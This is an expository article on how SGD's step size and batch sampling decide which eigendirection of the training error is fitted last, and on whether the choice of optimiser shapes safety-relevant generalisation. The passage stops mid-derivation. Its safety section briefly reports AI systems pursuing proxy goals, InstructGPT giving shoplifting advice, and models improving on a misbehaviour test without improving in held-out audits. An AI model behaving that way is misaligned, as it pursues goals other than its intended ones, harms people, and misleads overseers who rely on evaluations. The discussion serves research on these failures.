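# The implicit bias of SGD toward extreme-eigenvalue directions, and whether the choice of optimiser decides safety-relevant generalisation

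## What an optimiser chooses when many solutions fit the data

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a machine-learning model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its error on a set of training examples. The basic optimiser for neural networks is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small adjustments, each computed from a small sample of the data. Engineers usually choose an optimiser for speed. However, large models can fit the same training data in many ways, and the optimiser and its settings influence which fit training approaches and what error remains when it stops. Theorists have described this remaining error in terms of the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the training inputs. Whether such differences change a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data, particularly behaviour that matters for safety, is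 a separate, empirical question.

A model with two parameters can show how the problem arises. Suppose it predicts a number by multiplying each of two features by a weight and adding the results, and its only training example has features (2, 1) and label 2. The weights (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.4) all fit this example exactly. But on the input (0, 1), where the first feature is absent, they predict 0, 2 and 0.4 respectively. Since all three fit the training example equally well, something else about the training must determine which weights the model learns.

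The same problem occurs in realistic models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) fits a standard epidemic model to simulated early case counts. The model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D, but early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the data determine only that difference. Two pairs of values fitted the observed cases equally well but gave forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure found depended on its starting value of D.

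A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than the data can determine, so many settings fit the data perfectly. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of these settings rather than others, even without an explicit penalty favouring them. The broader term "inductive bias" also covers tendencies that come from the model's architecture. Implicit bias matters in practice because settings that fit the training data equally well can make different predictions on new data.

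### Loss, steps and stopping

The training loss is the average, over the training examples, of some measure of how wrong the model is. For a linear model with squared error it is

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where w is the list of weights, xᵢ the features of example i, yᵢ its label and n the number of examples. The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss in each parameter. Gradient descent (GD) repeats the step

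w ← w − η ∇L(w)

where η is the learning rate, or step size. GD uses every training example for every step. SGD shuffles the examples, splits them into batches, and takes one step per batch using that batch alone; the number of examples in a batch is the batch size. A step that lowers the loss on its own batch can raise it on the others. Practitioners often start with a fairly large learning rate and reduce it later. They also commonly use early stopping, which means ending the run before it reaches a minimum, for instance once the training loss is small enough.

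In the two-weight example, every gradient is a multiple of the training input (2, 1), so a run that starts at (0, 0) moves in a straight line along that direction and meets the set of perfect fits at (0.8, 0.4). This is the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit closest to the starting point in Euclidean distance. The same argument applies to any linear model with squared error. Each gradient, whether from one batch or all the data, is a combination of training inputs, so neither GD nor SGD can move in a direction perpendicular to all of them. If both converge, they converge to the same solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, contains a proof for gradient flow, the limit of GD as the step size goes to zero.

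The solution closest to the starting point may not generalise well. Suppose that only the first feature matters outside the training data. The correct prediction for (0, 1) is then 0, but the minimum-norm solution gives 0.4. In this case the second feature is spurious, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

### Steep and shallow directions

If the training inputs are the columns of a matrix X, the data matrix is the product XXᵀ. An eigenvector of this matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. For squared error, the training loss is bowl-shaped, and its curvature along each eigenvector is constant and proportional to the eigenvalue. These directions in parameter space are called eigendirections.

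*Direction Matters* (Wu, Braverman and colleagues, 2020) uses a two-feature picture that is easy to work through by hand. Suppose the two training inputs are (2, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 0. The data matrix has eigenvalue 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The only perfect fit is at the origin. Moving one unit away from it raises the loss by 2 along the steep first axis and by 0.5 along the shallow second one.

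The leftover error is the difference between the current parameters and the solution the run is approaching. Each GD step multiplies the error along an eigendirection by one minus the learning rate times the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.025, the factors are 0.9 on the steep axis and 0.975 on the shallow one. If the run starts 0.6 away from the solution on both axes, after fifty steps the error is about 0.003 on the steep axis and 0.169 on the shallow one. Late in training, the leftover error therefore points almost entirely along the shallow axis, which is called the run's convergence direction. Wu and colleagues proved that SGD can reverse this and converge along the steep axis at a moderate learning rate, where full-batch GD is stable but single-batch steps overshoot along the steepest directions.

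All of this concerns the leftover error and does not imply that the solution lies along an extreme eigenvector. Changing the two labels to 6 and 1 moves the solution from the origin to (3, 1), which lies along neither axis, but leaves the curvatures unchanged. A run that starts 0.6 from the solution along each axis still has leftover errors of 0.003 and 0.169 after fifty steps.

The earlier single-example case has eigenvalues 5 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to the direction (1, −2). The loss does not change along this direction, and the fits (1, 0) and (0, 2) differ only along it. GD and SGD never move along such a direction, so "the smallest eigenvalue" in this literature means the smallest one within the span of the training inputs.

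Kernel models can fit curved relationships and still have the same geometry. A kernel model uses a fixed rule to turn each input into a long list of features, and learns only the weights on those features. Equivalently, it predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples, using a similarity function called the kernel. The model's output can be a complicated function of the input, but it is linear in the weights, so the loss is still a bowl with eigendirections.

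D'Amour and colleagues analysed a closely related model, a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. They took the minimum-norm fit for two independent draws of the random weights. The two models had indistinguishable error on data like the training data, but a small adversarial shift of the inputs, chosen against one model, roughly tripled that model's error and left the other's almost unchanged. This shows how much two such models can differ, though ordinary changes in the data might produce a much smaller difference.

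### Speed, direction and destination

An optimiser can affect the speed of training, the direction of the error that remains when training stops, and the final solution. Much confusion in this area arises when people use evidence about one of these to support a claim about another.

Researchers usually focus on how fast an optimiser trains a network. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers rely too much on intuition from convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped and every sensible optimiser reaches the same minimum, differing only in speed. A neural network's loss has many separate minima, and different optimisers can reach different ones. On their account, the architecture fixes which functions a network can express, and the optimiser helps determine which of those functions training can reach.

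The contrast is slightly overstated, because a convex loss can also have many minima, and those of the single-example loss above form a line. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) discusses mirror descent, a family of methods that generalises GD by replacing ordinary distance with another convex function. According to the paper, such a method converges under suitable conditions to the perfect fit that minimises that function. If that function is close to the sum of the absolute weights, the two-weight model ends near (1, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.4), and its prediction for the input (0, 1) falls from 0.4 to about 0.

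Changing how a model is parameterised can have a similar effect. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, study linear models that express each weight through several layers of parameters. They relate the solutions that GD and SGD find to minimising a weighted sum of absolute values, and they quantify how the step size alters this bias. Pascanu and colleagues accept that changing the parameterisation may achieve whatever changing the optimiser can. Any claim about the optimiser therefore assumes a fixed architecture and parameterisation.

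Two runs converging to the same solution can stop at the same training loss with their remaining errors in different directions, because a small error along a steep direction can raise the loss as much as a larger one along a shallow direction. In a linear model, this difference disappears if both runs continue to zero loss, whereas a difference between the solutions that two runs converge to remains however long training lasts.

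### Generalisation that matters for safety

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train a model and those it receives later. Safety-relevant generalisation is how a model behaves on unseen inputs where its behaviour matters for safety. One form is emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

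Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a finite dataset always leaves some requests unseen, as Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) point out in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. Improving a related behaviour does not guarantee better refusal either. In the largest of three models, Wang and colleagues reduced learned sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, by 62% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Refusal of direct harmful requests rose by only 2.1% in that model and fell in the smallest one.

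The other is whether a model pursues the intended goal or a proxy that matched it in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, so a little well-chosen data can remove the ambiguity that implicit bias would otherwise resolve.

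Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the general pattern in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Two parameter settings can do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards, and inductive biases and chance determine which one emerges. Shah and colleagues offer InstructGPT, an early assistant that gave detailed advice on shoplifting, as a possible but ambiguous example from language models. Its training may have mostly rewarded informative answers to harmless questions, which is consistent with a goal of being informative regardless of harm. But the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the training may simply have rewarded answers like the shoplifting advice.

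A good score on familiar tests can be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained Claude models on ethical dilemmas resembling those in a test of misbehaviour. This lowered misbehaviour on the test but not in held-out audits. A much smaller dataset, in which the model advises users on their own dilemmas, matched the best test result and did better in a broader assessment. These models differed in their training data, so the experiment is not evidence about optimisers. It does suggest that data can have a large effect, so any comparison of optimisers has to keep the data the same.

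Eigenvalues are hard to relate to safety-relevant behaviour. Quintin, who reviewed sixteen papers on SGD's inductive biases for the forum LessWrong, considers the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network near a given setting of its parameters. The kernel's eigenvalues indicate how easily the network can learn various functions. Those functions are easy to rank by how rapidly they oscillate, but nobody has a good way to describe deception or power-seeking in the same terms. We therefore need behavioural evidence as well before we can draw conclusions about safety from a theorem about eigendirections.

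### What would count as a "yes"

For the choice of optimiser to decide safety-relevant generalisation, changing the optimiser should produce a difference at equal training loss, on unseen inputs, that is larger than the variation between random seeds. (A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial parameters and the order of its data.)

Comparing optimisers at equal training loss rules out a better overall fit to the training data as the reason their models behave differently. If one run fits its refusal examples better than another, it may refuse more often for that reason alone, and training the other run for longer could remove the difference.

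The unseen inputs have to be ones on which the candidate solutions give different outputs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that in two of its environments, every training method scored well on levels where the goal and its proxy coincide. Only levels where the two differ could reveal a policy that was following the proxy.

The comparison with seeds is the most demanding part, because models that differ only in their seed can score alike on ordinary tests and still behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, each with a different seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Among a hundred versions of the language model BERT with different seeds,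 scores on a sentence-similarity task ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, while the correlation between the models' judgements and real gender ratios in occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

With this much variation between seeds, single runs are nearly useless for comparing optimisers. If the standard deviation is 2.4 points, the difference between two runs of the same optimiser has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so a three-point gap between one SGD run and one run of a rival is weak evidence that the optimisers differ. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar argument for medical imaging, where variation between seeds means that more evidence is needed to call one method better than another. Twenty runs per optimiser would reduce the standard error of the difference in averages to about 0.8 points. Enough runs would make even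 a tiny difference detectable, but if an optimiser's average effect is small compared with the spread between seeds, the choice of optimiser makes some outcomes more likely without determining which one occurs.

Averages can also hide rare but important behaviours. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than a thousand agents in a simple maze. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many chose the line and others chose the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seed. In a further batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and yet strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a behaviour appears in one run in 512, an experiment with ten runs per optimiser would miss it about 98% of the time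 for each optimiser.

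## How step size and sampling decide which direction is fitted last

On a bowl-shaped loss, one short formula describes every step of full-batch gradient descent and shows which part of the error will remain longest. SGD needs a further calculation because each step depends on the curvature of a single batch, which can be much higher than the average curvature over all the data. This difference produces the reversal that Wu and colleagues proved.

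### The factor for each eigendirection

Let eᵢ be the component of the leftover error along eigendirection i, and let σᵢ be the curvature of the training loss in that direction. The numbering runs from σ₁, the steepest, to σₙ, the shallowest curvature that is not zero. (For the average squared error, σᵢ is 2/n times the matching eigenvalue of the data matrix XXᵀ.) Measured from its minimum, the loss is

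L = ½ (σ₁e₁² + σ₂e₂² + … + σₙeₙ²)

The slope along direction i is σᵢeᵢ, which involves no other direction. A GD step therefore changes each component separately:

eᵢ ← eᵢ − ησᵢeᵢ = (1 − ησᵢ) eᵢ

After t steps at a constant learning rate η, the component equals its starting value times (1 − ησᵢ)ᵗ. If the rate varies, the starting value is multiplied by each step's own factor. Chen and Nakatsukasa (2024), in *Eigen-componentwise convergence of SGD on quadratic programming*, call this derivation trivial but say they know of no earlier reference for the result.

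The speed of convergence depends on the size of the factor, |1 − ησᵢ|. When ησᵢ is close to 0, the factor is close to 1 and the error barely shrinks. When ησᵢ is exactly 1, a single step removes the error. When ησᵢ is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative, so each step overshoots the solution but lands closer to it than before. Above 2, each step lands further away and the error grows. GD is therefore stable only if η is below 2/σ₁.

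The factor |1 − ησ| is V-shaped in the curvature σ, with its minimum at σ = 1/η. Its largest value is therefore at one end of the range of curvatures, so GD fits either the shallowest or the steepest direction last. The factor is 1 − ησₙ at the shallow end and, once η is large enough for the steepest direction to overshoot, ησ₁ − 1 at the steep end. The two are equal when η = 2/(σ₁ + σₙ). Below that rate, GD fits the smallest-eigenvalue direction last, and between that rate and 2/σ₁ it fits the largest-eigenvalue direction last. Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi (2022), in *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods*, use these thresholds to separate "small" from "large" learning rates.

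For example, with curvatures of 4 and 1, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the factors are 0.6 on the steep axis and 0.9 on the shallow one, so the shallow error lasts longest. At 0.45, they are −0.8 and 0.55, so the steep error lasts longest. The only other requirement is that the run starts with some error in the relevant direction, which a random starting point practically guarantees.

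### Why the destination stays the same

Changing how fast each component shrinks does not change where a linear regression ends up. Neither GD nor SGD can move perpendicular to all the training inputs, and this is enough to prove the minimum-norm result. Take any perfect fit w and split its squared distance from the starting point w₀ into a part within the span of the training inputs and a part perpendicular to them. The first part is the same for every perfect fit, because fitting the data fixes w completely within the span. The second part is zero for the fit that GD and SGD reach. No other perfect fit can be closer to w₀. For a run that starts at zero, the solution is

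w* = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Y

where Y is the list of labels.

For the single training example (2, 1) with label 2, XᵀX is 5 and the formula gives (0.8, 0.4), as before. A run that starts at (1, 1) keeps a different perpendicular part and ends at (0.6, 0.8), so its prediction for the input (0, 1) is 0.8 instead of 0.4. If a run converges, its solution can therefore depend on the starting point, but not on the batch size or learning rate. Even if the error grows for a while, the growth stays within the span of the inputs, so the run still converges to the same solution when the learning rate drops.

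### Two examples by hand

The two-point example from Wu and colleagues, with inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) and average curvatures of 4 and 1, also shows how SGD can leave its error in a different direction from GD. Each point's loss curves along only one axis. The first point's loss, 4w₁², has curvature 8 on the steep axis, and the second point's loss, w₂², has curvature 2 on the shallow one.

With a batch size of one, each SGD step moves along one axis, and the curvature for that step is twice the average curvature along that axis. An epoch (one pass through the data) contains one step along each axis, and the order of the steps does not matter.

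At a learning rate of 0.275, GD's factors are 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 on the steep axis and 0.725 on the shallow one, so both errors shrink, the steep one much faster. SGD's factors are 1 − 2.2 = −1.2 on the steep axis and 0.45 on the shallow one, so its shallow error shrinks quickly, but its steep error grows by a fifth and changes sign every epoch. If the rate then falls to 0.025, SGD's factors become 0.8 and 0.95, and its steep error begins to shrink.

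Suppose both methods start at (0.6, 0.6) and run for ten epochs at 0.275 and thirty at 0.025. The errors are then as follows:

| | Steep axis, epoch 10 | Shallow axis, epoch 10 | Steep axis, epoch 40 | Shallow axis, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.024 | below 10⁻¹¹ | 0.011 |
| SGD | 3.7 | 0.0002 | 0.0046 | 0.00004 |

At epoch 40, SGD's error on the steep axis is about a hundred times its error on the shallow one, whereas nearly all of GD's error is on the shallow axis. Both runs are close to the origin and would reach it if they continued.

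However, SGD converges along the steep direction only if training stops in time. During the second phase, the steep error shrinks faster than the shallow error, so the ratio of steep to shallow error falls from about 18,000 at epoch 10 to about 100 at epoch 40. The two errors are equal about 57 epochs after the learning rate drops, and the shallow error is larger from then on. By that time both errors are around 0.00001, and most runs would have stopped. GD's shallow direction, by contrast, becomes more pronounced the longer it trains.

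SGD can also fit the steep direction last without the error in that direction ever growing. In this example, that happens at any constant rate between 0.2 and 0.25. At 0.225, SGD's factors per epoch are −0.8 and 0.55, exactly those of GD at 0.45. Whenever the inputs are perpendicular, an SGD epoch with batch size b and learning rate η has the same effect as one GD step at ηn/b. SGD uses each example's full curvature, while GD uses an average in which each example has a weight of only 1/n. This difference causes the reversal here, and randomness plays no part.

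This seems to conflict with Chen and Nakatsukasa's proof that, when SGD picks its examples independently at random, its expected error along each eigendirection shrinks by exactly the same factor as GD's. In the two-point example, each such step is equally likely to multiply the steep error by −1.2 or leave it unchanged. The average factor is −0.1, as for GD. But the squared error is multiplied by (1.44 + 1)/2 = 1.22 on average, so the typical error grows. The expected error shrinks only because errors of opposite sign cancel out when averaged across runs. The theorem is correct, but the expected error can be a misleading guide to where an individual run will be.

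For this reason Chen and Nakatsukasa also bound the expected square of each component. They find that errors along steep directions shrink fastest at first, and that later the speeds no longer differ clearly. Their analysis includes data that no weights can fit perfectly. There, individual examples still have nonzero gradients at the best solution, so SGD with a fixed step size usually keeps moving around it. Overparameterised models avoid this because every example's gradient is zero at a perfect fit.

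### The four theorems

Wu and colleagues extended the two-point calculation to n examples. They assumed that each input has a random length of at most 1 and a uniformly random direction in d dimensions, where d is at least some polynomial in n. With so many dimensions, the inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, so each non-zero eigenvalue of the data matrix is close to the squared length of one input. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ be the squared lengths and γ₁ ≥ … ≥ γₙ the non-zero eigenvalues.

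The labels are an exact linear function of the inputs, although Wu and colleagues say the results extend easily to labels with independent noise. The starting point must have some error on every training example.

To express the convergence direction as a single number, they use the Rayleigh quotient of the leftover error e within the span of the inputs:

R(e) = (eᵀXXᵀe) / (eᵀe)

The Rayleigh quotient of the error is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared error along each eigendirection. It equals γ₁ when the error lies entirely along the top eigenvector and γₙ when it lies entirely along the bottom one. In the two-point example, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and at epoch 40 the quotient is 3.9997 for SGD and 1.0000 for GD.

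Theorem 1 concerns SGD with batch size b, run in two phases. Apart from small corrections, the learning rate η is between b/λ₁ and b/λ₂ in the first phase and below b/(2λ₁) in the second. A step on a batch that contains example i multiplies the error along that input by roughly 1 − 2ηλᵢ/b. In the first phase this factor is below −1 only for the longest input, so the error along that input grows while the rest shrinks. By Theorem 1, with high probability, some choice of phase lengths brings the Rayleigh quotient to at least (1 − ε)γ₁, where ε is small. As in the two-point example, the result applies to a run that stops at a suitable time.

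Theorem 2 covers GD at any learning rate below about n/(2λ₁), where no component overshoots. After enough steps, GD's Rayleigh quotient is at most (1 + ε)γₙ. Theorem 3 gives the same result for SGD at learning rates below about b/(2λ₁). Together, the theorems imply that the reversal comes from combining small batches with a moderate learning rate, since SGD with small steps ends up in the same direction as GD.

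Research on the Kaczmarz method independently supports the small-step result. This method solves a system of linear equations by repeatedly choosing one equation and moving the current guess to the nearest point that satisfies it. Its randomised form amounts to SGD with a step that removes the error on one example without overshooting. Steinerberger's *Randomized Kaczmarz converges along small singular vectors* (2020) shows that the expected error along each singular vector decays exponentially, most slowly where the singular value is smallest. Singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues used here. *Where Have All the Kaczmarz Iterates Gone?* (2025) extends the analysis to systems with noise in both the matrix and the right-hand side. *Complex Stochastic Gradient Descent and Directional Bias in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Alpay and Battaglia, 2026) extends the small-step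 result to models with complex-valued parameters.

Theorem 4 compares test errors at equal training loss. An error that lies along eigendirection i and produces training loss α has squared length nα/γᵢ. Test inputs point in all directions equally, so the test loss is proportional to this squared length. For a given training loss, the test loss is therefore lowest when the error lies along the steepest direction, where γᵢ is largest. Moderate-rate SGD comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest estimation error possible at its training loss. The error of GD and small-rate SGD is at least about γ₁/γₙ times the lowest possible.

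Neither method can learn the part of the true weights that is perpendicular to every training input, and "estimation error" leaves it out. With 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions and true weights in a random direction, this part makes up about 99% of the weights' squared length. In such high dimensions, the factor γ₁/γₙ therefore applies to only a small part of the total test loss.

The first-phase window is also narrow. If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.98, the rate for single-example batches must lie between 1 and about 1.02. If all the inputs have the same length, there is no window. The gap between λ₁ and λ₂ must also exceed a correction of order n/√d. When the squared lengths are uniformly distributed, the two largest typically differ by about 1/n, so d must grow at least as fast as n⁴. A hundred examples would require on the order of a hundred million dimensions or more. Wu and colleagues point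 out a less delicate version in which the rate lies between b/λᵣ and b/λᵣ₊₁ for some larger r. SGD then converges within the span of the top r eigenvectors, without singling out the first.

They connect Theorem 1 to two common practices. Practitioners often raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size b, and the limits of the theorem's window also scale with b. They also keep the rate high after the loss has stopped falling, which on the paper's account gives SGD time to fit the shallow directions while it cannot yet fit the steep ones. However, the loss rises exponentially in the theorem's first phase, from 0.9 to about 28 in ten epochs in the two-point example, whereas practitioners usually see a plateau. Something in a real network must therefore limit the growth, such as curvature that changes during training.

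### Full-batch descent with very large steps

The V-shaped curve of factors has already shown that GD can fit the steepest direction last if its rate is high enough. Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, worked out a case in two dimensions before Wu and colleagues wrote their paper. The input is (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the training set has three examples. With probability 3/4, two of them share one input and the third has the other. If (1, 0) is the repeated input, the training loss is

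L = (2/3)e₁² + (1/3)e₂²

with curvatures of 4/3 and 2/3. At a learning rate of 1.5, GD's factors are −1 and 0. The steep error changes sign at every step without shrinking, and the shallow error disappears after one step. When the rate then drops to almost zero, only the steep error is left to remove. If training stops at a small loss ε, all of that loss comes from the steep axis. A run that takes tiny steps from the beginning stops with nearly all its error on the shallow axis.

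The two inputs are equally common outside the training set, so the test loss is ½(e₁² + e₂²). Both runs have the same training loss, but the test loss is about 0.75ε for the run that began with large steps and almost 1.5ε for the other. The example has no sampling noise. Nakkiran calls it a toy problem and notes that its loss has only one basin, whereas a network's loss has many, and that the early learning rate may influence which one a run enters.

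Beugnot and colleagues extended this to kernel models with GD at a constant rate, and they also bound the resulting difference in test error. They assume neither random batches nor nearly perpendicular data, but the range of suitable rates is very narrow. If σ₁ is 1 and σₙ is 0.001, GD fits the steepest direction last only at rates between 1.998 and 2. In the middle of that range, each step multiplies the error by −0.999 in the steepest direction and by about 0.998 in the shallowest, so the ratio of steep to shallow error takes some 2,300 steps to grow tenfold. If the second-steepest curvature is close to the steepest, separating those two directions takes even longer. Beugnot and colleagues say that they do not necessarily advocate such rates for kernel regression, and that their aim was to understand a practice from deep learning. They also describe avoiding the narrow range by using a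 rate at or above 2/σ₁ for a limited time and then reducing it.

Wu and colleagues have a different objection, that GD would need a learning rate too large to be numerically stable on large datasets. Theorem 1 formally includes GD as the case where the batch is the whole dataset, but the first-phase rate must then be at least n/λ₁, which is at least n because no input is longer than 1. With 100 examples, GD would need a rate of about 100, while single-example SGD needs about 1. Wu and colleagues make the same criticism of Nakkiran's "large" rate.

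That objection depends on the inputs being nearly perpendicular. When the inputs have nothing in common, averaging the loss over n examples divides the curvature from each one by n, so GD needs steps n times larger to compensate. If the inputs share a strong common component, as images with similar backgrounds do, the steepest curvature of the average loss stays about the same however many examples there are, and so does the step size at which GD begins to fit the steep direction last. The obstacle is then the one Beugnot and colleagues describe, a narrow range of step sizes just below the point where training diverges.

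### Tests on synthetic data and clothing images

Wu and colleagues drew 100 inputs in 10,000 dimensions, with lengths between 0.5 and 1, for their synthetic test. SGD used one example at a time. In the moderate regime, its learning rate was 1.05 for 2,000 epochs and then 0.1 for another 1,000. In the small-rate regime, the rate was 0.2 for 10,000 epochs. The Rayleigh quotient approached its maximum for SGD at the moderate rate and its minimum for both SGD and GD at the small rate, consistent with the theorems.

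The test does not meet the theorems' formal conditions. The theorems assume that n/√d is small, but here it is 1. At a rate of 1.05, about five of the 100 inputs would be long enough to overshoot with growing error, instead of just one. The effect appeared anyway, so it does not depend on the extreme dimensions and precise rate that the proof requires. But the inputs still had random, nearly perpendicular directions, so the test does not show what happens with correlated inputs.

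Wu and colleagues also trained a five-layer convolutional network on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, using 2,000 images for training and 60,000 for testing. SGD had a batch size of 25. The moderate schedule started with a step size of 0.01 and dropped to 0.001 after a quarter of the run, while the small schedule stayed at 0.001 throughout. They ran each of the four combinations of optimiser and schedule with ten random seeds.

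The curvature of a network's loss varies with the parameters, so they divided the Rayleigh quotient by the largest curvature at the current parameters. They also used the gradient in place of the leftover error. On a quadratic loss, the gradient is the error multiplied by the curvature in each direction, so this measure gives extra weight to steep directions, but it can still rank methods. SGD at the moderate rate had a relatively high quotient, and both methods at the small rate had relatively low ones.

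Averaged over the ten runs, SGD reached a test accuracy of 82.5% at the moderate rate and 81.8% at the small rate, while GD reached 81.5% and 81.6%. Moderate-rate SGD was more accurate than moderate-rate GD in nine of the ten runs (paired t-test, p = 0.0043) and more accurate than small-rate SGD in eight (p = 0.012).

The average advantages are 1.0 and 0.6 points, while the standard deviation between seeds for moderate-rate SGD is about 0.6 points. One poor GD run, at 78.4%, accounts for a fifth of the larger gap. These results are reasonable evidence that the training method affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that the convergence direction is the reason. Theorem 4 compares methods at the same training loss, whereas all four methods here followed fixed schedules and did not stop at a common loss. They also used weight decay, an explicit penalty on large parameters, so implicit bias was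 not the only influence on the solution.

A further experiment with six learning rates bears on whether GD could reproduce the effect. It used 2,000 images and a batch size of 25, so under the scaling for perpendicular inputs, GD would need a rate of 0.8 to match SGD at 0.01. GD failed to converge even at 0.16. This result supports Wu and colleagues' view that the necessary rate is impractical, but the experiment also counts against their model as a description of the network. If the examples' effects on the parameters were nearly perpendicular, GD should converge at rates about 80 times as high as SGD can. SGD failed at rates above 0.08, so the two limits were close together, probably because the images share steep directions, which the theorems assume they do not.

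### Kernel models

*The Directional Bias Helps Stochastic Gradient Descent to Generalize* (Luo, Huo and Mei, 2022) extends the theorems to kernel regression. The model's output for a new input x is a sum over the training examples, α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x), and training adjusts the coefficients α. The Gram matrix K contains the kernel's value for every pair of training examples. The training loss is ‖y − Kα‖²/(2n), where y is the list of labels, and its curvature along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue γ is γ²/n. When K is invertible, the only perfect fit is α = K⁻¹y, so GD and SGD again converge to the same solution.

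Luo and colleagues assume a diagonally dominant Gram matrix instead of nearly perpendicular inputs. Every off-diagonal entry is much smaller than every diagonal one, so each training example is far more similar to itself than to any other. They note that this is common when the features are sparse and high-dimensional, as with some kernels for text, image retrieval and biological sequences. They also acknowledge that it is undesirable in classification and clustering, because examples so unlike one another carry too little information for those tasks.

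Luo and colleagues' results closely follow those of Wu and colleagues. SGD starts with a learning rate between about 2/λ₁² and 2/λ₂², where λ₁ and λ₂ are now the two largest diagonal entries, and then drops to one below about 1/λ₁². For suitable phase lengths, the leftover error in α lies close to the top eigenvector of K, in a sense that averages over the random choice of examples. GD at rates below about n/λ₁² converges along the bottom eigenvector, and the proof for GD uses diagonal dominance only to limit the step size. Luo and colleagues also show that SGD's estimation error is close to the lowest possible at its training loss, while GD's is at least about γ₁/γₙ times the lowest.

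Luo and colleagues verify diagonal dominance for several popular kernels, including polynomial and Gaussian ones, on inputs of length 1. For these kernels, every diagonal entry is then the same, so λ₁ equals λ₂ and no learning rate satisfies the condition on SGD's first phase. A Gaussian kernel has this problem whatever the length of the inputs, because the similarity of any input to itself is 1. The SGD theorem therefore applies only when the diagonal entries differ, for instance with a polynomial kernel and inputs of varying length.

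They used such a kernel in a simulation with ten training points and five test points, each with 100 features. SGD ended with a higher Rayleigh quotient and a lower prediction error than GD, even though GD reached a lower training loss. However, they report a first-phase learning rate of 0.1 for SGD. The diagonal entries of their Gram matrix are at most about 1.02, so their theorem requires a rate of at least 1.9. Unless their code scales the gradient differently, the simulation does not test the regime the theorem describes.

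Their neural network experiment is larger than the one by Wu and colleagues. They trained a six-layer residual network, which has connections that skip layers, on 1,500 FashionMNIST images with 20 random seeds. SGD again had a batch size of 25. The moderate schedule used a learning rate of 0.2 for 5,000 steps and then 0.02 for 15,000, and the small schedule used 0.02 throughout. At the moderate rate, average test accuracy was 83.2% for SGD and 81.4% for GD. At the small rate, it was 81.9% for SGD and 79.5% for GD. Moderate-rate SGD had the highest accuracy for all 20 seeds, and it also had a higher relative Rayleigh quotient than GD at either rate.

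The small-rate results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Both methods took 20,000 steps at the same small rate, where Wu and colleagues' theorems predict that they converge along the same direction. But SGD was 2.3 points more accurate, a larger gain than the 1.3 points it got from the moderate schedule. One possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales this network's internal signals according to the other examples in the batch. Reducing the batch from 1,500 images to 25 therefore changes the function being trained as well as the direction of the steps.

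## When leftover training error changes predictions on new inputs

Wu and colleagues compared SGD and GD on test inputs that vary equally in all directions. On other inputs, the advantage of SGD with a moderate learning rate can disappear or reverse, because an error along a direction affects predictions only to the extent that new inputs vary along that direction.

### The same error under two sets of inputs

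Let δ be the leftover error, the current weights minus the solution the run is approaching. For an input x, the prediction differs from the solution's prediction by δ·x, and the square of this difference is δᵀxxᵀδ. Averaging over the training inputs gives

training loss = ½ δᵀTδ

where T is twice the average of xxᵀ over those inputs. The eigenvalues of T are the curvatures σᵢ of the previous section. Averaging over the new inputs instead gives

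loss on new inputs = ½ δᵀUδ

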